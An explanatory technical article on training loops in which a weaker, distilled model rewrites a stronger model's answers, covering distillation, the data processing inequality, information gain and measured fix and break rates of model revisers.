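# When a Weaker Model Revises a Stronger Model's Training Data: Information Gain and Error Reinforcement

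## What is the loop in which a distilled model rewrites its teacher's data?

A large language model learns first from web pages and books, and then from a much smaller set of example questions with good answers. People used to write those answers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this later stage of training, that strong models now largely write them instead, because most human writers cannot match the models at the scale developers need. Developers usually filter the models' answers, and sometimes have another model rewrite them.

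The model that does the rewriting may be weaker than the one that wrote the text, and it may have learned its trade from that same text. The full loop then runs as follows:

1. A strong model, the *teacher*, answers a set of prompts.
2. A developer trains a smaller or otherwise weaker model, the *reviser*, on those answers.
3. The reviser rewrites the teacher's answers.
4. The developer trains a further model, the *successor*, on the rewrites. Often the successor is the teacher itself or its next version, and it can then serve as the teacher in another round.

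This loop might not work. Whatever the reviser learned in step 2 came from the teacher, so the teacher may get back only what it already had, including its mistakes. But editing is easier than writing, and people often improve the work of others more skilled than they are.

### Distillation, pseudo-labels and blind spots

Step 2 is an instance of *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). Write *q* for the teacher's distribution and *p* for the student's. Training minimises the cross-entropy

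$$H(q,p) = -\sum_z q(z)\log p(z) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where *z* runs over the possible next tokens. The first term on the right depends only on the teacher. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student is from the teacher, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. A perfect student is therefore an exact copy, wrong answers and all, and the truth appears nowhere in the formula. In everyday use, as Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, points out, the word means something looser: training a weaker model on text that a stronger one produced. The target is still the teacher, with a single text standing in for the full distribution.

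A *pseudo-label* is an answer that a model generates and a developer then treats as true. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) uses pseudo-labels to train two models that start from the same base. One writes responses to instructions, and the other writes instructions that fit responses. Each model learns to recover the genuine half of an instruction-response pair from the half that the other model generated.

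In *self-training*, a model trains on its own pseudo-labels. In a recent version, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model writes problems, checks them, trains on those that pass, and repeats the process. The teacher is a running average of the student's own weights. *On-Policy Self-Training* argues that a better teacher improves the next round by writing better problems, giving more accurate targets and letting fewer wrong samples through the check. Averaging also filters out short-lived changes, which protects against random errors but not against mistakes the model makes consistently. A checker with the same weights as the writer will tend to pass those mistakes. The model then grows more confident in its own wrong pseudo-labels, which researchers call *confirmation bias*.

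Such persistent mistakes come from *blind spots*, classes of inputs on which a model errs systematically without detecting the errors. Suppose a teacher has learned that every year divisible by four is a leap year. It will get 1900 wrong however the question is worded, and sampling a thousand more answers will not expose the error, because they will all agree. Repeated sampling can expose a slip in long division, because the slip appears in only some attempts. A reviser that learned about calendars from this teacher has probably learned the same wrong rule.

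### Why use a weaker reviser at all?

The first reason to use a weaker model as the reviser is money. In the project described in *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), human experts needed 129 person-days to examine 6,000 of 52,000 question-and-answer pairs. At that pace, the full set would take about 1,100 person-days. A strong model could do the work instead, but it is slower and more expensive to run than a small one. Chen and Varoquaux (2024) add in their survey, *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, that a small model tuned for one task can beat a large general one at that task. They also treat "small" as a relative term, since Meta's LLaMA-8B is small compared with OpenAI's GPT-4 but large compared with BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters. Whether a reviser is "weaker" also depends on the task, since it can be much worse than its teacher at mathematics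 and still be good at tidying paragraphs.

Developers often want a rewrite to tidy the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason by rewarding correct final answers without constraining the reasoning itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model became very good at mathematics but wrote badly, sometimes switching between English and Chinese mid-argument. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes similar faults in an internal R1 model, whose text was accurate but too long, poorly formatted and prone to overthinking. A model can repair these faults without being able to solve the problem itself.

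Safety edits are similarly appealing because a developer can train one reviser to remove harmful advice and run it over text from many sources. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) applies this idea at the earliest stage of training. A finished model rewrites the continuations of ordinary text passages for a new model to learn from, and also judges texts for quality, safety and factual accuracy.

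The rewritten data may preserve the teacher's mistakes in cleaner prose, and many rewriting instructions almost guarantee this. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) gives four variants of its rewriting prompt, all of which tell the model to keep the same final answer. That is sensible there because the text being rewritten is a reference answer. But if a model follows the same instruction when editing a teacher's unchecked answers, it keeps every wrong answer. In the leap-year case, the successor would receive a clear, well-formatted explanation that wrongly gives February 1900 29 days.

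Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements about which of two answers is better are noisy but have little bias, while machine judgements have little noise but a lot of bias. Something similar probably holds for rewrites. Polishing a passage removes noise but makes the remaining bias harder to see, because an inspector might have checked a garbled passage more closely.

### Four features that separate the pipelines

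Many published systems use a model to rewrite training data, but most differ from the loop in a way that changes what we can conclude from their results. Four features matter most.

If the reviser learned from people's corrections to several thousand answers, any improvement may come from those people's knowledge. A reviser trained only on the teacher's answers has no other source of knowledge except its own earlier training on web text. The data processing inequality is a theorem that makes this restriction exact.

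A reviser that learned from a strong teacher can use the teacher's knowledge to correct other people's errors when it edits web pages. If it edits the teacher's own answers, however, they may contain errors that it also learned from the teacher. Some revisers rewrite questions instead of answers, as in *Ladders of Thought* (2026), where one set-up uses a single separate model to supply all the answers.

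A reviser given the draft can keep a correct answer that it could not have found itself, but it can also copy a wrong one. The alternative is to have the weaker model answer from scratch and compare the results. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) does this and trains only on items where a weak and a strong model reach the same final answer. The paper uses this filter because strong models can learn to mimic a weak model's errors. Agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct if the two models err on different questions, but not if they make the same mistakes.

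How much the successor can gain from rewritten data depends on whether it is the teacher or a less capable model. A less capable successor can gain a great deal even if the reviser only improves the formatting, because the data carry the teacher's knowledge. The teacher can improve only if the rewrites contain something it did not already produce reliably.

Four pipelines combine these features in different ways. Liu and colleagues trained CoachLM on about 2,300 revisions by human experts, had it revise drafts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and trained a LLaMA model on the output, so both the reviser's training and the successor differ from those in the loop. *RefineX* (2025) trains a small reviser on edits by a larger expert model and gives it the text to edit, but that text comes from the web, and the cleaned pages are used to pre-train other models. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains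 the original model on revisions of its own drafts, but its revisers learned from corrections and preferences supplied by people and other models. In the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline, the reviser has had some training on data from a model related to the teacher. It edits the teacher's drafts, and the successor is the teacher's next version.

### Which links have been tested?

DeepSeek's pipeline comes closest to the whole loop. R1-Zero, the teacher, produced several solutions to each of thousands of problems. DeepSeek kept only those with a correct final answer and a readable format, using a computer algebra program to compare mathematical expressions. DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, then rewrote the reasoning and wrote a readable solution. Its instructions for the solution told it to stay faithful to the original reasoning and ended with "Do not try to solve the question yourself."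 The paper also describes human annotators who rewrote some of the reasoning as examples for a language model to imitate and checked the model's output.

V3 was a much weaker reasoner than R1-Zero, scoring 39.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) against R1-Zero's 77.9%, although a cap on the length of V3's answers may account for part of the gap. According to the V3 report, V3 had also learned partly from data generated by an internal R1 model, which the report does not identify as R1-Zero. R1-Zero, V3 and the successor R1 were also all built on the same pre-trained base, which is a second reason they might share blind spots.

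After training on the small revised dataset, the first version of the successor scored 59.0% on AIME, well below its teacher. On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, its score rose from 46.6% to 71.7%. DeepSeek attributes the loss in reasoning to the small size of the dataset. These scores are not enough to conclude that revision improved the style and damaged the mathematics, because DeepSeek reports no comparison model trained on the same solutions without revision. Further training, much of it with rewards for correct answers, brought the finished R1 to 79.8% on AIME.

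The answer check at the start is an *external signal*, meaning information about the truth that does not come from the models in the loop. Test suites, proof checkers and human corrections can also provide one. A loop is *open* if it has an external signal and *closed* if it doesn't. DeepSeek's loop had external signals at several points, so its success is weak evidence of how a closed loop would perform.

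Evidence on the separate links is much better. Distillation clearly transfers skill from teacher to reviser. In the V3 report, adding R1-derived data to an older model's training raised its score on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark from 74.6% to 83.2% and nearly doubled the length of its answers. For the link from reviser to successor, *Ladders of Thought* varied the size of the rewriting model from 7 to 72 billion parameters. One arm kept the source of the answers fixed, and the other changed it along with the rewriter. The paper concludes that the rewriter influenced the final model more than the teacher did, because rewrites that distort a question's meaning do harm however good the teacher is. This is a reason to be wary of careless revisers, but the result applies only to rewritten questions.

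Research on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trains on a weak model's answers, bears on the same link. Chen and Varoquaux cite work in which the strong model learned to outperform its weak supervisor. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, cautions that the strong model still fails on hard problems that the weak one cannot predict accurately. Both can be true, since a model can improve on average without improving on the hardest problems. In the basic version of these experiments, though, the weak model produces its own answers instead of editing a stronger model's draft.

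Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the complete loop. Such a test would need a reviser distilled from the teacher alone. It would also need two successor models given the same prompts and the same amount of training, one trained on the teacher's drafts and the other on the rewrites. Until someone runs this test, conclusions about the loop have to come from theory and from evidence about its parts.

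### A running example

A small made-up case will help to keep the quantities apart. Take 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The teacher gets 900 right. The reviser, working alone, gets 700 right. These totals leave open how many questions *both* models get wrong, which could be anything from none to 100. If their errors were independent, the counts would be:

| | Reviser right | Reviser wrong | Total |
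|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Teacher wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

*Error correlation* is the extent to which two models miss the same questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Here, the accuracies predict 30 shared misses, and a distilled reviser is likely to have more. In the extreme case, it misses all 100 questions that the teacher misses, along with 200 others.

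Rewriting can be measured by its *fix rate*, the share of wrong answers that the reviser makes right, and its *break rate*, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the reviser ignored the drafts and substituted its own answers, the table would give a fix rate of 70% and a break rate of 30%. The dataset would still get worse, because 900 of the drafts were right and only 100 were wrong. The reviser would fix 70 answers and break 270, leaving 700 correct. A reviser that reads the draft and mostly leaves it alone could have quite different rates.

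Without an answer key, the developer can see that the two models disagree on 340 questions, but not which 70 of those the reviser gets right. The developer also cannot tell the 30 questions that both models get wrong from the 630 that both get right.

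## Can a reviser trained on the teacher's outputs add information?

A reviser that knows only what it learned from the teacher's answers cannot add information about the truth. This follows from a theorem, but the theorem applies to few real revisers. Even where it applies, it doesn't rule out gains in accuracy, because "information" here has a technical meaning quite different from accuracy.

### The data processing inequality

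Let *X* be the correct answers to some set of questions. It counts as a random variable because whoever is asking does not know the answers. The entropy *H(X)* measures that uncertainty in bits, with one bit for each yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The *mutual information* between *X* and some data *D* is the amount by which seeing *D* reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(X;D) = H(X) - H(X\mid D).$$

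The conditional version, *I(X;Z | D)*, is the further reduction that *Z* brings to someone who already has *D*. Neither quantity can be negative.

Now suppose someone makes *Z* out of *D*, using random numbers if they like but with no other access to *X*. Anyone who already has *D* then learns nothing more about *X* from *Z*, so *I(X;Z | D)* = 0. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov chain and write it *X → D → Z*. What *D* and *Z* jointly reveal about *X* is the information in one of them plus whatever the other then adds. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total is the same in either order:

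$$I(X;Z) + I(X;D\mid Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z\mid D).$$

Here *I(X;Z | D)* is zero and *I(X;D | Z)* cannot be negative, so

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

This is the *data processing inequality*. Processing can preserve information about *X* or lose it, but cannot add to it.

In the closed version of the loop, the chain runs from the truth *X* to the teacher *T*, the teacher's data *D*, the reviser *R* and the revised data *D′*. Therefore

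$$I(X;D') \le I(X;D) \le I(X;T).$$

The reviser reads *D* again when it rewrites, but this adds no information, because the reviser was itself trained on *D*. Starting the successor from the teacher's weights adds none either. The successor then comes from *T* and *D′*, and *D′* came from *T*, so the successor still cannot have more information than the teacher. Only a successor that starts out less capable than the teacher has room to gain from *D′*.

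### Adding a signal from outside

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the bound to pipelines with an external signal *S*, such as the verdicts of a proof checker. The trained model *Z* now comes from *D* and *S* together, so

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D).$$

The first term on the right is the information the data already contain about the truth. The second is the information the signal adds to the data. A very reliable signal adds nothing if it only repeats the data, while even an unreliable one can add information if it makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues call a pipeline information-open when the second term is positive, which makes the distinction between open and closed loops exact. The formula gives only an upper limit, because a model can fail to learn from a good signal.

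The running example shows how large the second term might be. Suppose the 1,000 questions are factual, with "yes" and "no" equally likely and mistakes equally common in both directions. The correct answers then contain 1,000 bits of information, and the teacher's answers, 900 of them right, supply about 531. The answers of a weaker reviser that gets 700 right, with errors independent of the teacher's, raise the total to about 575, a gain of 44 bits.

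Where the two models disagree, the teacher is right 270 times out of 340, so the best policy is to follow the teacher every time. Those 44 bits therefore cannot raise the number of correct answers above 900. They do help show which answers to trust, because 95.5% of the answers on which the models agree are right.

A closed-loop reviser is different, even if it also gets 700 right. If the teacher's data are bare answers, nothing in them shows which are wrong, so on average the reviser must change right and wrong answers at the same rate. To end up with 700 right, it changes a quarter of the answers, right and wrong alike.

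| | Independent reviser | Closed-loop reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's errors fixed | 70 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Teacher's right answers broken | 270 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| Agreements with the teacher | 660 | 750 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 95.5% | 90% |
| Information added | 44 bits | 0 bits |

Agreement with the closed-loop reviser is not evidence that an answer is correct, since the 90% figure is just the teacher's own accuracy. With an answer key for a few hundred questions, a developer can check whether the reviser changes wrong answers more often than right ones. If it does, it is using information beyond the answers themselves, though that information may come from the wording of the drafts rather than from outside knowledge.

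### What counts as external?

Li and colleagues count proof checkers, test environments, fixed marking criteria, frozen judges and fixed teacher models as external signals. Their main requirement is that the signal must not drift along with the model during training, as a judge can when it trains on its own verdicts.

A judge can be stable without adding information. A frozen copy of the teacher never drifts, but anyone who has the teacher also has the copy, so *I(X;S | T)* = 0. If the teacher gets worse during later training, the copy may help it recover some of what it lost, but cannot take it past its starting point. The same is true of a reviser whose only source was the teacher. A teacher is external to its student because it has knowledge the student lacks, but this does not make the student external to the teacher.

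A reviser trained on the teacher's outputs can still add information, usually because it learned from web text before it saw any of the teacher's answers. If that text explained why 1900 was not a leap year, and the teacher never learned the rule or has since lost it, the reviser can supply it. How much the reviser can add depends on how much the two models' knowledge overlaps. In DeepSeek's pipeline, V3 and R1-Zero share a pre-trained base, so any knowledge that V3 had and R1-Zero lacked must have come from V3's later training or been lost during R1-Zero's. Distillation may also shrink the difference, since pulling the reviser's answers towards the teacher's could erase the knowledge that would make its revisions useful.

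A different architecture can help indirectly, because two networks that learn from the same web pages may retain different facts, and one can then supply what the other missed. But if both learn only from the teacher's answers, a different architecture can't add facts that those answers lack.

Human edits, the results of running code and retrieved documents can all carry information that the teacher lacks. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a self-play system built around source documents, turns this into a condition on its marking criteria. Write *G* for the criteria, *d* for the document and *q* for the task. The system requires

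$$I(G;d\mid q) = H(G\mid q) - H(G\mid q,d) > 0,$$

so the criteria must depend on the document in ways that the task does not give away. This guarantees a connection to the document, but not to the truth. Criteria drawn from a badly mistaken document would pass.

More sampling from the teacher cannot add outside information about the truth, because the random numbers that vary the samples are unrelated to it. Extra samples can still bring a small student closer to the teacher's level. They also give an external signal more candidates to select from, which is how Li and colleagues explain the role of randomness. The information in that selection comes from whoever makes it, and can be up to ten bits when one draft is picked out of 1,024.

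Whether a loop is open also depends on what *X* stands for. A developer who tells the reviser to write in a single language adds information about what readers want but not about the answers to mathematics problems, so the same loop can be open for style but closed for correctness.

### How closed are real loops?

Several papers from 2026 use the inequality to derive limits on self-improvement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, consider a model that repeatedly writes its own training data and trains on them. If neither step uses outside signal about *X*, the model's information about *X* cannot increase from one round to the next. This limit, which they call "Generative Containment", holds for any algorithm the loop uses. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states the conclusion more bluntly: "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported." It recommends that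 every self-improvement result report two numbers, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion from the cross-entropy formula for distillation. Since the ideal student is an exact copy, matching a predecessor has no built-in direction of improvement. A reviser changes the target. The ideal successor now matches the revised distribution, and whether it is better than the teacher depends entirely on whether the revisions were. Zenil and colleagues make the corresponding point about filtering. If a developer gives each example *x* a weight *w(x)*, training pulls the model towards

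$$P_w(x) = \frac{w(x)P(x)}{Z_w},$$

where *P* is the original distribution and *Z<sub>w</sub>* keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Nothing in the training loss distinguishes good weights from bad ones. Whoever or whatever chose the weights belongs in the account of where the gain came from.

The usual reply is that successful pipelines are rarely closed, and Zenil and colleagues mostly agree. They give the example of a chess program that generates all its own games. The rules and the definition of a win are fixed outside the program, so the loop is open even though it uses no human games. The outside share of the data also doesn't have to stay large. In their simplest model, each round mixes the current distribution with a fixed reference distribution. If the reference's share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model still converges to the reference. But if it falls as 1/4, 1/9,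 1/16 and so on, the corrections shrink too quickly and half the original discrepancy remains permanently.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a small intervention matters. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study called Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers critiqued and revised their own work for ten rounds. Informational change per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round increased it again. This measures how much the text changed, not whether it became more correct.

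### Information is not accuracy

A closed loop can improve a model's benchmark score without adding any information. For example, someone who answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has perfect information about the correct answers, since reversing each response gives the right one. Reversing the responses raises the score but leaves their mutual information with the correct answers unchanged.

Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems without an answer key. In their method, one model writes the problems and a second attempts each of them eight times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the second model earns a reward for matching it. The average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.58% to 53.55%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.27% to 58.94%. The developers supplied outside information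 through their choice of prompts and filters, but they did not supply answers to the problems.

Much of the gain probably came from ability the model already had. Suppose a model solves a problem in five attempts out of eight. The vote picks the right answer, and training on it can make the model give that answer nearly every time. If a wrong answer wins the vote, the same training reinforces it. A reviser that mainly makes the teacher's answers more consistent could likewise raise scores while reinforcing errors.

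The paper's central measure needs similar care. *Learnable information gain* is the extent to which a new round of data is harder to predict than the previous round, for a small language model that has just trained on that previous round. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain at round *t* is

$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the distribution of the data in round *t* and all quantities are averages per token. The truth, *X*, appears nowhere in this formula. A reviser that introduced a batch of original mistakes would score well on it.

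The measure works well as a warning that the data have become repetitive. Wang and colleagues monitored six training methods for 15 rounds and found that the gain fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level gave an average accuracy of 46.32% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 39.01% at round 15.

One of the six runs complicates the simple contrast between open and closed loops, because it got worse despite having an external signal. It checked its answers against the ground truth, but its accuracy peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by round 15. Over the same period, the average number of different correct solutions it found per problem dropped from 2.6 to 1.4.

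### Information that a learner can reach

Mutual information also doesn't reflect how much computation is needed to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. In principle, the message and the public key determine the plain text, so decryption adds no mutual information, but it helps a reader who lacks the computing power to work out the plain text. Xu and colleagues define *usable information* as the improvement in prediction that a particular family of models can get from the data. Processing can increase this quantity, which they describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says the same effect is not a violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality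 holds for mutual information but not for usable information.

Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of 1,024 entries, all zeros except for a single 1. Reading the whole list reveals the position of the 1, which is worth ten bits. A reader who can check only half the entries gets 5.5 bits on average. Checking more entries gives the reader more information, even though the list stays the same.

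A reviser can do this kind of work on a teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher writes that February 1900 had 29 days, but elsewhere correctly writes that 28 February 1900 was a Wednesday and 1 March was a Thursday. Those weekdays are consecutive, so a reviser that compares the two dates can correct the first answer without outside knowledge of leap years. The loop is still closed and the inequality still holds, because the correction was implicit in the teacher's data. The closed-loop reviser in the table could not do this because its teacher supplied only bare answers to separate questions.

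*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inequality is a poor guide to synthetic data for this reason. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing itself. Everything AlphaZero learned follows from the rules and a short training program. Shannon's theory attributes information only to things that are uncertain, so by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The same problem arises in mathematics. A theorem's truth is fixed, so strictly speaking its entropy is zero, and the inequality reduces to zero being no greater than zero.

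Their alternative, *epiplexity*, measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can take from data. The shortest description of the data combines a model with whatever the model leaves unexplained, and epiplexity is the length of the model. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 applications of a simple rule. One rule produced patterns that the models learned almost at once, and another produced what was effectively noise to the models. A third, just as short, produced structure that the models kept learning as training went on. In another experiment, they wrote the same chess games in two orders. Putting the final board before the moves made the games harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from them.

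Rewriting can therefore change what a successor learns even when it adds no facts, and some rewrites are easier to learn from. Epiplexity does not measure whether the extra structure is true or useful for a given task. To supply the computation that adds structure, a weaker reviser has to work longer on a draft than the teacher did, or do an easier task. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that setting and checking problems is often easier than solving them, which lets a model with fixed knowledge generate useful training data for itself. They still expect this process to stop producing useful data unless the model seeks new material from outside.

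### What a rewrite mostly teaches

Even when a reviser does have something to add, its corrections arrive mixed with a great deal else. Li and colleagues separate the two with a second formula. Let *Q* be the question, *Y* the model's answer and [*Y*] the class it belongs to, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The information that a training signal *S* carries about the answer splits into

$$I(Y;S\mid Q) = I([Y];S\mid Q) + I(Y;S\mid [Y],Q).$$

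The first part is whether the answer is acceptable, and the second is which of the acceptable answers it is. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit, all of it about the first part. A written answer provides information about both. If 1,024 wordings are equally good and equally likely, specifying one of them takes ten bits. This comparison slightly understates the value of written answers, because a model that never finds an acceptable answer learns nothing from repeated rejections but might learn a lot from one good example.

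Li and colleagues also argue that models first learn whichever pattern is easiest to pick up, though they acknowledge that the formula does not imply this. In one project, they trained a judge to recognise correct solutions. By accident, all the correct examples came from Google's Gemini models and all the incorrect ones from MiMo, whose answers were shorter and terser. The judge learned to recognise length and style instead. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Accuracy began to rise again once they balanced the sources.

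Revised data have a similar imbalance. A reviser might correct the date in one answer about 1900 and change the tone of ten thousand others. The successor would then have ten thousand examples of the new tone but only one of the century rule.

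## When does a weaker reviser fix more errors than it introduces?

The successor trains on both the reviser's corrections and any mistakes the reviser introduces. Whether the corrections outnumber the mistakes depends on the teacher as well as the reviser, because a good teacher leaves few errors to fix and many correct answers that the reviser could make wrong.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the share of the teacher's answers that are right, *f* the reviser's fix rate and *b* its break rate. The right answers after revision are the ones that were right and survived, plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed:

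$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. This is positive only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The right-hand side is the teacher's number of correct answers for every wrong one. It is 1 for a teacher with 50% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The teacher in the running example answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so its reviser must fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks correct ones.

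Suppose the reviser fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks only 5% of right ones. It fixes 30 of the teacher's 100 errors but breaks 45 of the 900 right answers, which leaves 885. If the teacher had started with 500 right answers, the same reviser would have fixed 150 and broken 25, for a total of 625. The gains and losses balance at an accuracy of *f*/(*f* + *b*), which here is 85.7%. (If the rates stay constant over many rounds, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, repeated revision moves accuracy towards the same figure.)

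*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to correct wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the break-even condition and shows that it limits how many right answers a reviser can break, however many errors it fixes. If the teacher is 95% accurate, a reviser that breaks more than one right answer in 19 adds more errors than it removes, even if it fixes every one of the teacher's errors.

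A weaker reviser that replaces every draft always introduces more errors than it fixes, as it did in the running example. To fix more than it introduces, it has to leave most of the correct drafts alone.

The two rates also change with the task, the instructions and the drafts. As a teacher improves, it probably stops making the easy mistakes first, leaving errors that are harder to fix. The reviser's fix rate would then fall as the required ratio rises.

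### Rewriting in practice

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for open models revising their own answers without outside help. In a result close to the worked case, Llama-3.1-70B began with 89.3% of its answers right on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It fixed 35.0% of its errors but broke 5.4% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also fixed 35.0% of its errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It broke 19.1% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at only 17.4%. That starting score is far below what the model usually gets on GSM8K, so in some of the "fixes" the model may only have finished or reformatted its first answer.

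Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded requests to reconsider their BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request did the least harm, while pressing the models to switch answers added more errors than corrections. When OLMo-3-7B could choose whether to keep or change its GSM8K answers, the same 533 answers were correct before and after, so it fixed no errors and introduced none.

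Many older experiments report only the accuracy before and after revision, not the rates at which the reviser fixed errors and broke right answers. Reitich reanalyses one by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after checking its own work. It had only nine errors to fix, so it must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers. To improve on its starting accuracy of 95.5%, it would have needed to fix errors at more than 21 times the rate at which it broke right answers.

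*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six strong models on eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. Each model criticised a solution step by step and then corrected it. When the models worked on their own solutions, five of the six lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 3.3. Its largest gains came on two benchmarks where its first answers had been much worse than the other models', and it lost more than 20 points on each of two science benchmarks.

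The same models did better with other models' solutions, improving accuracy by between 5.1 and 15.6 points. But Tang and colleagues had made half of those solutions right and half wrong, so a reviser only had to fix errors more often than it broke right answers. They also gave three of the models a separate set containing only wrong solutions, which measures the fix rate directly. If the fix rate was the same in the mixed set, the rest of the score there gives the break rate. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rates come out roughly as follows:

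| Benchmark | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken (estimated) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 85% | 8% | 91% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 47% | 17% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 19% | 37% | 34% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 52% | 30% |

On the easy problems, this reviser could just about improve the solutions of a teacher that was 90% accurate. On the two hardest sets, it would introduce more errors than it fixed even if the teacher was right only half the time. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, it fixed 41.5% of wrong solutions and broke about 30% of right ones, so it would fix more than it broke only if the teacher's accuracy was below 58%.

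Those break rates are probably too high for a strong teacher's drafts. Tang and colleagues preferred correct solutions from weaker models, which often reach the answer through muddled steps, and they left out questions that every model had answered correctly. But Llama-3.1-70B was at least as strong as most of the models that wrote the solutions, and a weaker reviser would probably have fixed fewer errors.

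### How a draft can mislead its reviser

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, revised answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rather than its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Seven of the 30 were right before revision.

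| Reviser | Wrong drafts fixed (of 23) | Right drafts broken (of 7) | Right after revision (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After training on its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 9 | 1 | 15 |

Wang, Song and colleagues conclude that the distilled model could not tell right answers from wrong ones and often spoiled the right ones. However, it spoiled two of only seven right answers, so the exact break rate means little. The improvement in the fix rate is clearer. Both the training on the model's own critiques and the reinforcement learning that followed used outside information. For the first, they kept only critiques that ended in the correct answer, according to an answer key. The second combined rewards for correct answers with GPT-4o's scores for the quality of the model's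 reflection.

The distilled model averages 55.6% on the same benchmark when it works alone, or about 17 problems out of 30. When it was given drafts to revise, it solved six. The drafts seem to have kept it from solving problems it could have solved alone, perhaps because it followed their reasoning instead of starting again. Even the best-trained version scored higher when it worked from scratch (63.1%) than when it revised these drafts.

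Reitich's experiments show the effect in both directions on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of them alone, but only 67.4% after seeing worked solutions by Mistral, which is weaker at this task. Mistral solved 34.6% alone and 85.2% after seeing Llama's solutions. The second case resembles the loop, since the weaker model starts from the stronger one's work. Mistral's 85.2% should be compared with Llama's 83.8%, because a developer who skipped the revision would have kept Llama's answers. Mistral got 426 problems right and Llama got 419, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement. The result does show that a much weaker model can pass on a stronger one's answers almost intact.

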